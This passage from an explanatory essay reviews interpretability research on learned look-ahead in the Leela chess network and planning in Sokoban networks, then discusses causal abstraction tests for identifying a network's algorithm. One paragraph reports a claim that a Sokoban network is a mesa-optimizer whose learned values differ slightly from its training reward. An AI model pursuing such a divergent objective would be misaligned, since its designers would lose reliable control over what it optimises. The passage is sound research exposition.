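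Newer Leela networks are stronger. Engines built on the network that Monroe and colleagues trained have won elite computer tournaments that included Stockfish. The most detailed evidence about look-ahead still comes from the older network, which the studies below ran without outside search.

### Three kinds of evidence for look-ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Erik Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has one winning first move and a known best line of at least three moves, counting both players' moves, so the third is the first player's second. They discarded puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, since simple heuristics might be enough for those. They also discarded puzzles that the Leela network they studied got wrong, because a network that misses the best line may not represent it. About 22,500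 puzzles remained.

This selection favors sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply goes to the same square as the first move, compared with 47% in the original set. The effects described below are weaker in the other 17%. In one typical puzzle, White puts a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4.

The first method, activation patching, is a causal intervention. The researchers made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example by adding or moving one piece. They chose alterations that greatly changed Leela's output but barely changed the weaker network's. Then they ran Leela on the original position, replacing the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position, and measured the change in the log odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. A large drop meant that the original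 activations had carried information that the output depended on.

Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the first move's target, patching any other square lowered the log odds by at most 0.55 on average across puzzles, which would take 50% down to 37%. In the knight sacrifice, the altered square mattered most in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones. Information about h4, the rook's future square, therefore seems to reach g6, the knight's square, before the network outputs a move.

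To find the route, Jenner and colleagues used ablation, which means setting part of a network to zero and measuring how much its performance drops. An attention head has a weight for every pair of squares, which controls how much information passes from one to the other. In a head called L12H12, zeroing only the weight from the third move's target square to the first move's target square lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. The network has about 1.5 million such weights. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights in that head together had a much smaller effect.

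Other heads follow the movement of a particular piece. Of the network's 360 heads, 22 link squares a knight's move apart, 27 a bishop's move and 29 a rook's move. In puzzles with longer lines, the researchers blocked information leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that would arrive there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the same heads at a random square, had little effect. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the network apparently uses its rook heads to compute what a rook there would attack, although h4 is still empty.

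The third method is probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read a fact from a network's activations. This probe had to name the third move's target square $t_3$, given the first move's target $t_1$:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\big(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t_1} + c\big)$$

Here $h_y$ holds the activations on square $y$, the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$ come from training the probe, and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. After layer 12 the probe was 92% accurate. On a copy of Leela with random weights it was only 15% accurate, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself. The patching and ablation results suggest that the rest of the network uses this information.

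All three methods follow only the best line of play, so the results support look-ahead but don't settle whether the network searches. A network could learn a sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook move to h4 as a single pattern. It would still need activations on h4, a route from h4 to g6, and information that a probe could read, but it would not have to generate any alternatives. The piece-movement heads are harder to explain as one memorized pattern, because they seem to take a general rule about how a piece attacks and apply it to a position that hasn't arisen yet.

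### Longer lines and second candidates

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves (the first player's third and fourth). Patching the fifth move's target square affected the output in most groups of puzzles. A probe for the seventh move did poorly, but better than on a random network, so the limit of the network's look-ahead seems to be close to seven moves.

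The mechanism depends heavily on the kind of position. L12H12 matters most when the opponent's reply captures on the first move's target square. When the three moves go to three different squares, no single head matters much. L12H12 also has more effect in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, has more effect in lines that don't. These differences look more like a set of specialized parts than one general procedure. However, L12H12 responds to the same pattern of captures whether it occurs in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven, so at least one part works at several depths.

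Cruz also looked for alternative lines of play, using 609 puzzles in which Leela gave about half its probability to each of two first moves, which begin lines A and B. Patching the target square of B's third move often made A's first move more likely, and vice versa. This suggests that the score of each first move depends on where its own line leads. It doesn't show that the network compares the lines before its output, because the probabilities must add up to one, so lowering the probability of B's first move raises that of A's.

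That is close to the working criterion for search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports similar evidence from a newer Leela network, which has largely separate, parallel pathways for different candidate moves. But the effects were smaller in the two-line puzzles than in the single-line ones, and Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

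### Correct moves that the last layers discard

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied what happens when look-ahead works and Leela still plays the wrong move. They adapted the logit lens, which is used to read an answer from the middle of a network. To see which move Leela would choose after a given layer, they zeroed out everything later layers would add and passed the result to the usual output step.

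Moves read this way get better with depth, but unevenly. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose to about 1000 by layer 5 and had reached only 1117 by layer 11. It then climbed to 1670 at the penultimate layer and 2268 at the output. In one puzzle, the preferred move changed from a queen move to a greedy capture, then to a check, then to a quiet rook move, and only at the end to the winning knight sacrifice. Throughout the middle layers, the ranking of moves is almost uncorrelated with the final ranking.

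Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten when some intermediate layer prefers the correct first move but the network's final output doesn't. They looked for these among difficult puzzles, selected as Jenner and colleagues had done. They also required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once play reached those positions. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved under the basic selection rules, so forgetting isn't rare. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the best line ends in checkmate.

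All three kinds of evidence for look-ahead reappeared in these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. In 61.6% of cases, zeroing the key weight in L12H12 did more damage than zeroing the rest of that head. The probe reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

An intermediate layer could still have found the right move by a heuristic, while look-ahead ran in parallel without affecting the choice. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the penultimate layer ranked the correct move first. When they cut the L12H12 weight, the correct move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 5.8% when they cut the strongest other weight in the head. Cutting a similar weight in a second head as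 well raised the figure to 44.4%. These are lower bounds, since the information can take other routes. The results show that look-ahead was necessary for many of the intermediate solutions, but some of the rest may have come from heuristics.

What replaces the correct move is usually something quieter. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, while the network plays a move that is neither a capture nor a check in 68.3%. To measure this shift, Sandmann and colleagues used concepts such as king safety from the handwritten scoring rules of an old version of Stockfish. For a concept $c$ and position $s$, the preference at layer $\ell$ is

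$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ at that layer and $s_m$ is the position after it. Early and middle layers favor moves that create threats or expose the opponent's king. Later layers give more weight to the safety of the player's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats.

They then tried to reverse the shift by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to the activations. The best setting reduced the network's sensitivity to the opponent's threats just before the final layer. It raised the share of 10,000 general puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. It also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose the setting. Steering in random directions helped far less.

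This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the errors, but steering toward attack would help with puzzles anyway, because the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of the forgotten ones. The same steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than restore discarded answers. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their concepts only tracked types of move. Move type explained part of the effect, but three of the four safety concepts worked better than it predicted. The researchers don't describe how the network implements the preference.

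To test whether the network was just reproducing a bad training target, researchers ran the self-play search from Leela's training on every puzzle and compared its visit counts with the network's output.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Search's weight on the correct move (mean) | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Penultimate layer's probability for it (median) | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Final layer's probability for it (median) | 15.9% | 79.5% |
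| Training loss at the penultimate layer | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Training loss at the final layer | 2.22 | 0.52 |

These positions probably never occurred in training, where the search would have taught the network the right move, so the network was applying habits from other positions. The table also suggests that such habits can survive training because they are right on average, even though they override correct look-ahead in thousands of positions. The final layer raises the loss on forgotten puzzles but lowers it on solved ones, and the average over both sets falls from about 1.21 to 0.98. In ordinary games, the layer adds about 600 rating points.

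Leela therefore contains both look-ahead and heuristics, and either can decide the move. It partly resembles the grid program that runs a full search, discards the result and applies a rule, but Leela discards the result only in some positions. If Leela finds a puzzle's solution and then discards it, someone who sees only the outputs would probably think it failed to look ahead. The network may also have found and discarded the right move in some of the near misses in the puzzle tests of Miłosz and colleagues, where the right move was usually its second choice.

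Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks, although they ran their causal tests on only one. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes a similar case in a newer network. White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network assigns that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The paper traces the checkmate's lower probability to features that put too much weight on defending another pawn. Any program that reliably searched one move deep would have played the checkmate.

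### Plans in a Sokoban network

The clearest account of a learned planning process comes from Sokoban, in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The networks in these studies were trained by reinforcement learning, without any example moves from a search program. They received rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step.

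Their design also differs from Leela's. Three layers run three times before each move and keep their activations for the next move, so the network can continue a computation across moves. Each layer's activations form a grid that matches the board.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next be pushed off it. Probes trained on the network's activations did far better than probes trained on the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, though often with gaps or errors. Over successive steps, the route sometimes changed from a short one that was blocked to a longer one.

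They then tested whether these plans control behavior. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path, and 200 in which a box could be pushed along a short or a long path. The network normally chose the short path. They added the probe's directions to the activations to mark the short path as unused and the first step of the long path as planned. This made the network solve the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of the player levels, depending on the layer, and in 56% to 81% of the box levels. Random directions of similar size worked in 4% to 34%.

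*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* goes further and identifies much of the mechanism from the weights. The network's three layers each have 32 channels, or grids of activations, and the paper identifies 59 of the 96 as path channels. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what the path channels carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to 37 path channels chosen at random still cut it by 41.3%.

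The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

- Weights that detect boxes, targets and the player switch on a few squares beside each one. These are the first pieces of a route.
- Other weights extend each piece a square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favor straight lines, and turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights that extend a route carry these values back along it, which erases its last few steps and lets another route form. The paper calls this a form of backtracking.
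- Where two routes leave a square in different directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.

In one level, a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. The network at first represents both routes with similar strength, but one soon becomes slightly stronger and suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the weights that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active.

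The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but after the researchers multiplied its route-extending weights by 1.4, it could solve a 40 × 40 level. This is strong evidence that they had identified the right weights. They also found the same types of component in four other networks trained from different random starts.

### More time to plan

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) made a network of the same design process the opening position for six extra steps before its first move. It solved 4.7% more levels, and the gain was larger on levels with long solutions. On the levels that it solved only with the extra time, the network without that time pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. During the extra steps, the plan that the researchers decoded from the activations with probes became longer and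 more accurate. Bush and colleagues saw the same improvement, and found that it appeared during training at about the time the plans became readable.

The network also gains time without help. At the start of a level, the player often walks in a circle and returns to the same square without touching a box. This looks like a mistake, since every step costs reward, but several results suggest that training favors it because the plan keeps improving in the meantime:

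- When a circle began, the plan scored 51 out of 100 for accuracy, against 68 at comparable moments without one. It then improved by 0.96 points per step instead of 0.60.
- Six extra computing steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles.
- When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the player followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of levels.
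- Networks trained with an option to wait, at a lower penalty than moving, used it more as it became cheaper. The total time spent in circles and waiting stayed roughly the same.

Some circles may still be accidents. But together the results are hard to explain with fixed rules that map the board directly to an answer, since such rules would gain nothing from processing the same position again. The results fit a process that needs several rounds to finish. That process isn't a copy of a standard algorithm, however, because the extra time a level needed had no relation to the number of positions that $A^*$ examined on it.

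### Does the Sokoban network search?

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the Sokoban network they studied does not search. They defined search as generating several plans, predicting the outcome of each and choosing the plan with the highest value. Using probes, they found plans that changed over time, but they did not find alternative plans represented at the same time or a value assigned to any plan.

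The later study of path channels found that the network represents rival routes as two candidate directions for the box. Targets along a route strengthen its direction, and obstacles weaken it. The stronger direction suppresses the other and determines the next push. This meets the working criterion in levels like the one with two equal routes.

The comparison is cruder than in a textbook search because the network compares directions at one square rather than complete solutions with a predicted reward for each. The activations don't record how long a route is, even though every step reduces the reward. The network usually takes the shorter route because it extends all routes at the same pace and the shorter one connects first, which is also how breadth-first search finds shortest routes. Built-in differences between the weights can break ties. Someone who thinks search requires an explicit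 estimate of each plan's outcome could reasonably decline to call this search.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* makes the stronger claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer, with a learned value function that differs slightly from the training reward. The evidence for this claim is weaker than the evidence for the planning process, because the "value" is a pattern of excitation and suppression spread over many channels, and the paper lists ways it differs from an ordinary value function. The three Sokoban studies are also not fully independent, because they share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso.

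The Sokoban results show that training that rewards only a network's actions can produce an internal search, even in a network with 1.29 million parameters and no examples of search to learn from. Training a network to imitate a search program's moves also scores only its outputs, so it could in principle have the same effect. None of the three studies trained a network on such moves, so they don't show how often this would happen.

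Two differences suggest that a chess network would search less than a Sokoban network. The Sokoban network is recurrent, which makes repeated steps easier to learn, and it can delay a move until its plan is ready, whereas Leela must choose a move after one pass. Recurrence may not be essential, since Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a Sokoban network without it. A Sokoban plan can also be represented as a set of arrows on the board, and each extension depends only on neighboring squares. A chess plan has to allow for an opponent's replies, and one move can change what pieces on the far side of the board can do. This may be why the evidence from Leela is strongest for short, forcing lines in which the opponent has only one sensible reply.

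## Whether internal evidence singles out one algorithm

The interventions on Leela and the Sokoban networks showed that certain activations affect the choice of move. To establish that a network runs a particular algorithm, researchers must also show that changing its activations has the effects the algorithm predicts. They usually test this with causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. Several algorithms can pass the test, and the number depends on how freely researchers may match an algorithm's variables to a network's activations.

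### Swapping one variable at a time

The test uses the same swaps as interchange intervention training but leaves the network's weights fixed. Researchers propose an algorithm and map each of its variables to a part of the network, specifying which activations there stand for which values. They then copy that part's activations from a source input into a run on a base input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. For a variable $V$ mapped to the activations $\Pi(V)$,

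$$\mathrm{IIA}(V) = \frac{1}{|X|^2} \sum_{b,\,s \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{Swap}(\text{algorithm}, b, s, V) = \mathrm{Swap}(\text{network}, b, s, \Pi(V))\big]$$

where $X$ is the set of inputs, $b$ is the base, $s$ is the source, and the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. When there are too many pairs to test, researchers use a random sample.

For example, a small network can compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1:

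$$h_1 = r(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = r(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

As before, $r$ replaces negative numbers with 0. The network answers 1 if $y$ is above 0.5. A candidate algorithm computes "$x_1$ OR $x_2$" and "$x_1$ AND $x_2$", and answers 1 if OR is true and AND is false. We map OR to $h_1$ and AND to $h_2$, and count any positive activation as "true".

Suppose the base is (1, 1), the source is (0, 1), and we replace the base's value of AND with the source's. The algorithm now has OR true and AND false, so it outputs 1. In the network, $h_1$ stays at 2 and $h_2$ falls from 1 to 0, so $y$ rises from 0 to 2 and the network also outputs 1. The network and the algorithm agree on all 16 pairs for each variable, which gives both variables an IIA of 1. If we map OR to $h_2$ instead, they agree on only 6 of the 16 pairs, for an IIA of 0.375. The test can therefore reject a wrong account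 of a network whose ordinary outputs are all correct.

Internal evidence doesn't always single out one algorithm. The same network also scores 1 for an algorithm that counts the 1s and checks whether the count is exactly one, if the two units together represent the count. The two accounts are compatible, because OR and AND together determine the count.

### Counting the explanations that fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for conflicting explanations. They trained networks on simple logic gates and kept the networks small enough to list the possible explanations. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They found 85 circuits in it, meaning subsets of units and connections that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed. They then labeled each circuit's units with logic gates that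 fit the units' activations, and found an average of 535.8 valid labelings per circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching the network for places where the algorithm's variables could be. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labeled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians omit networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several gates at once reduced these counts, probably because it left fewer spare units, but the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates.

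The circuit counts overstate the problem. The circuit search tests each part of the network only by its outputs, so it faces a smaller version of the difficulty that internal evidence is supposed to solve. Many labelings also differ only in cases that never occur. In one circuit that Méloux and colleagues list in full, a unit receives the NAND and the NOR of the two bits, and both "OR" and "copy the NAND" are valid labels for it. Those labels disagree only when NAND is false and NOR is true, which is impossible.

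Interventions were more selective. In another network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas that all compute XOR, and only four had a perfect mapping. The swaps ruled out 52 candidates that output tests could not. The remaining ambiguity matters only if the surviving candidates differ on the point being studied. For example, if every surviving account of a chess network included a step that compares what different moves lead to, researchers could conclude that the network searches, even if they didn't know which account was right.

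Networks with only a few units may be unusual, so Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a similar question about three pretrained language models. The models answered questions that combine two facts, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. Yavuz selected 12 units and gave them their activations from a simpler question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" For 28 of 32 questions across the three models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") to the final one ("Scar"). Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 units. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no unit in common were each enough to change the preference.

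This happened for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model was less confident but only 4 of the 13 on which it was more confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. Separate subsets may also carry copies of the same information, which would make the location ambiguous but not the algorithm.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that setting activations to zero can be misleading. Zeroing 12 units reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random units did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 units' activations with those from questions about other capitals also did almost nothing. The units had nearly the same activations for every question, so they probably carried no information about any particular city. Replacing activations with those from a similar input, as in activation patching, therefore gives better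 evidence about what a part of the network represents.

### A mapping that fits any algorithm

A variable rarely has its own units in a trained network, so researchers often use distributed alignment search. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes this method as keeping the network and the algorithm fixed and training only the mapping between them. The mapping converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates, and converts the result back. The conversion is usually a rotation, so each variable corresponds to one or more directions in activation space.

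Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the conversion to be so simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm has a perfect mapping to any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
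- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer on every input, as the algorithm does.

The conditions are weak because large networks typically come close to meeting the middle three. They are enough because every layer still contains full information about the input, so a complex mapping can recover the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's variable itself. After a swap, it can choose activations that make the later layers give the required answer. The mapping then carries out the algorithm, regardless of how the network computes its output. If the mappings are unrestricted, the test can't distinguish between algorithms that give the same outputs, so looking inside the network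 adds nothing to the evidence from its input-output behavior.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) compares the theorem to an old worry of the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that any physical system can count as running any program if the interpretation is loose enough.

Sutter and colleagues also trained complex mappings to see whether the problem arises in practice. In one task, a network received two pairs of items and had to decide whether both pairs matched or neither did. A complex mapping between a two-step algorithm for this task and a randomly initialized network reached an IIA of more than 80%. In another task, a language model had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. Randomly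 initialized language models of every size tested reached an IIA of 100%.

These untrained networks can't do the tasks, so they don't meet the theorem's last condition. The mappings must have supplied the missing ability. But training didn't always find a good mapping. In the matching task, the score for an algorithm that copies the first item stayed near 50%. In the sentence task, a mapping trained with one set of names scored badly on names outside that set.

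### Which mappings to accept

One reply is to allow only linear mappings. Each layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so it can easily use information that lies along a direction, but it might need many further steps to extract what a complex mapping finds. Results from the sentence task support this restriction. In a model with 410 million parameters, complex mappings scored nearly 100% before training and throughout it. Linear mappings scored nearly that high only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. But a linear test would miss variables that some networks store in non-linear form.

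Linear mappings can also succeed when they shouldn't. In the grid program that runs a full search, discards the result and applies the one-cell rule, let $u$ be the search's answer and $v$ the rule's, with 0 for "right" and 1 for "down". The program outputs $v$, but suppose a researcher believes it outputs $u$. Swapping $u$ alone never changes the output, so this hypothesis gets an IIA of only 52% on the training layouts, which is how often two of them happen to have the same answer.

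Now suppose the researcher makes a linear change of coordinates and describes the same two numbers by $u$ and $v - u$. The difference $v - u$ is 0 on every training layout because the rule and the search agree there. Swapping in a new $u$ while holding the difference at 0 gives $v$ the new value too. The output then always matches the hypothesis, for an IIA of 100%, even though the program does not use its search result. The mistake shows up on a layout with a dead end, where $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, so the difference is −1. If the source's answer is "down", the swap leaves $v$ at 0 and the program outputs "right", while the hypothesis predicts "down".

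Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that this happens in language models. If one direction distinguishes the inputs and another changes the output, a linear mapping can join the two even if the model never connects them. They prove this for linear mappings in general and, under stricter conditions, for rotations. One of their examples is Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. The candidate algorithm has a variable for whether the ones digits produce a carry. Rotations didn't find this variable, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping seemed to.

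Removing the two directions that the mapping used lowered the model's accuracy only to 98.8%. A similar mapping could also use the carry signal to change the sum by amounts other than ten, which no step in ordinary addition would do. These results undermine the apparent evidence for a carry variable, but they don't show that the model has none, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part and this one might represent the carry in non-linear form.

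Another reply is to penalize complex mappings instead of banning them. This would count against the mappings in the theorem's proof, which may need to treat every input separately. However, there is no agreed way to weigh complexity against accuracy, and researchers who train probes have argued over the same trade-off for years. A penalty also wouldn't have helped with the grid program, where the misleading mapping is a single subtraction. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one is more useful. If the same kind of mapping does equally well on both, its success doesn't come from anything that training produced.

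Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, or to give causal reasons for leaving a part out. This would block the theorem's proof as it stands, because the proof relies on keeping information in units that no variable of the algorithm uses. It would also correct the mistake about the grid program, since deleting the search changes none of the answers. But the requirement would be hard to meet for large networks. Even the detailed account of the Sokoban network left out some channels that affect its play.

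The most permissive reply is to accept any explanation that correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Geiger and colleagues define implementing an algorithm this way and place no limit on the mapping between algorithm and network. They add that an implementation in this sense may explain very little. In their view, good explanations also predict what a system will do on new inputs and after further training. For example, if a child judges whether two pairs of pictures are alike by checking each pair for a match, the child should still succeed when arrows replace the pictures. If the child fails, the proposed algorithm was wrong or too general.

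For search, I'd put the most weight on this last requirement, because we mainly care which algorithm a network uses in order to predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs. The new inputs must differ in kind from those used to find the mapping. In the grid example, the false hypothesis would again score perfectly on fresh layouts from the training distribution. Using linear mappings, comparing with untrained networks and removing the supposed variable are useful safeguards, but a false explanation can pass some of them.

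### Changing the value of a future position

A test for search should target the network's evaluations of what its moves lead to, because these distinguish search from heuristics. Researchers could look for an internal value for the position after each candidate move, predict which move the network will choose if they change one of these values, and then make the change.

Suppose moves A, B and C lead to positions that a network values at 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. If it chooses by comparing these values, the results should be:

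| Change | Predicted move |
|---|---|
| None | A |
| A's position to 0.65 | A |
| A's position to 0.55 | B |
| A's and B's positions to 0.40 | C |

A network that relies on heuristics could pass this part of the test. Chess networks score every move before choosing, so lowering A's score would make the network choose B, however it computed the score. Researchers would also have to show that the value comes from a representation of the future position. If A puts a rook on h4, they could change the activations that represent the rook there, for instance to represent a pawn blocking its attack. The value of A's position should then fall by a predictable amount, and the network should switch to B only if that value drops below B's. Restoring the old value while leaving the attack blocked should make the network choose A again.

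Another check is possible in chess because different first moves can lead to the same later position. If a network stores one value for that position, changing that value should alter the scores of both moves. There would be no reason to expect this if the network used a separate rule for each move. But a searching network might store the value twice, so a negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one.

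To guard against misleading mappings, researchers could find the values using ordinary positions and then test them on Chess960 positions or on types of puzzle they had excluded. They could also repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the network. Existing experiments provide part of the evidence needed. In Sokoban, researchers changed the network's planned route but did not change how it evaluated a route. In Leela, researchers did not set the value of a future position and predict which move would replace the best one.
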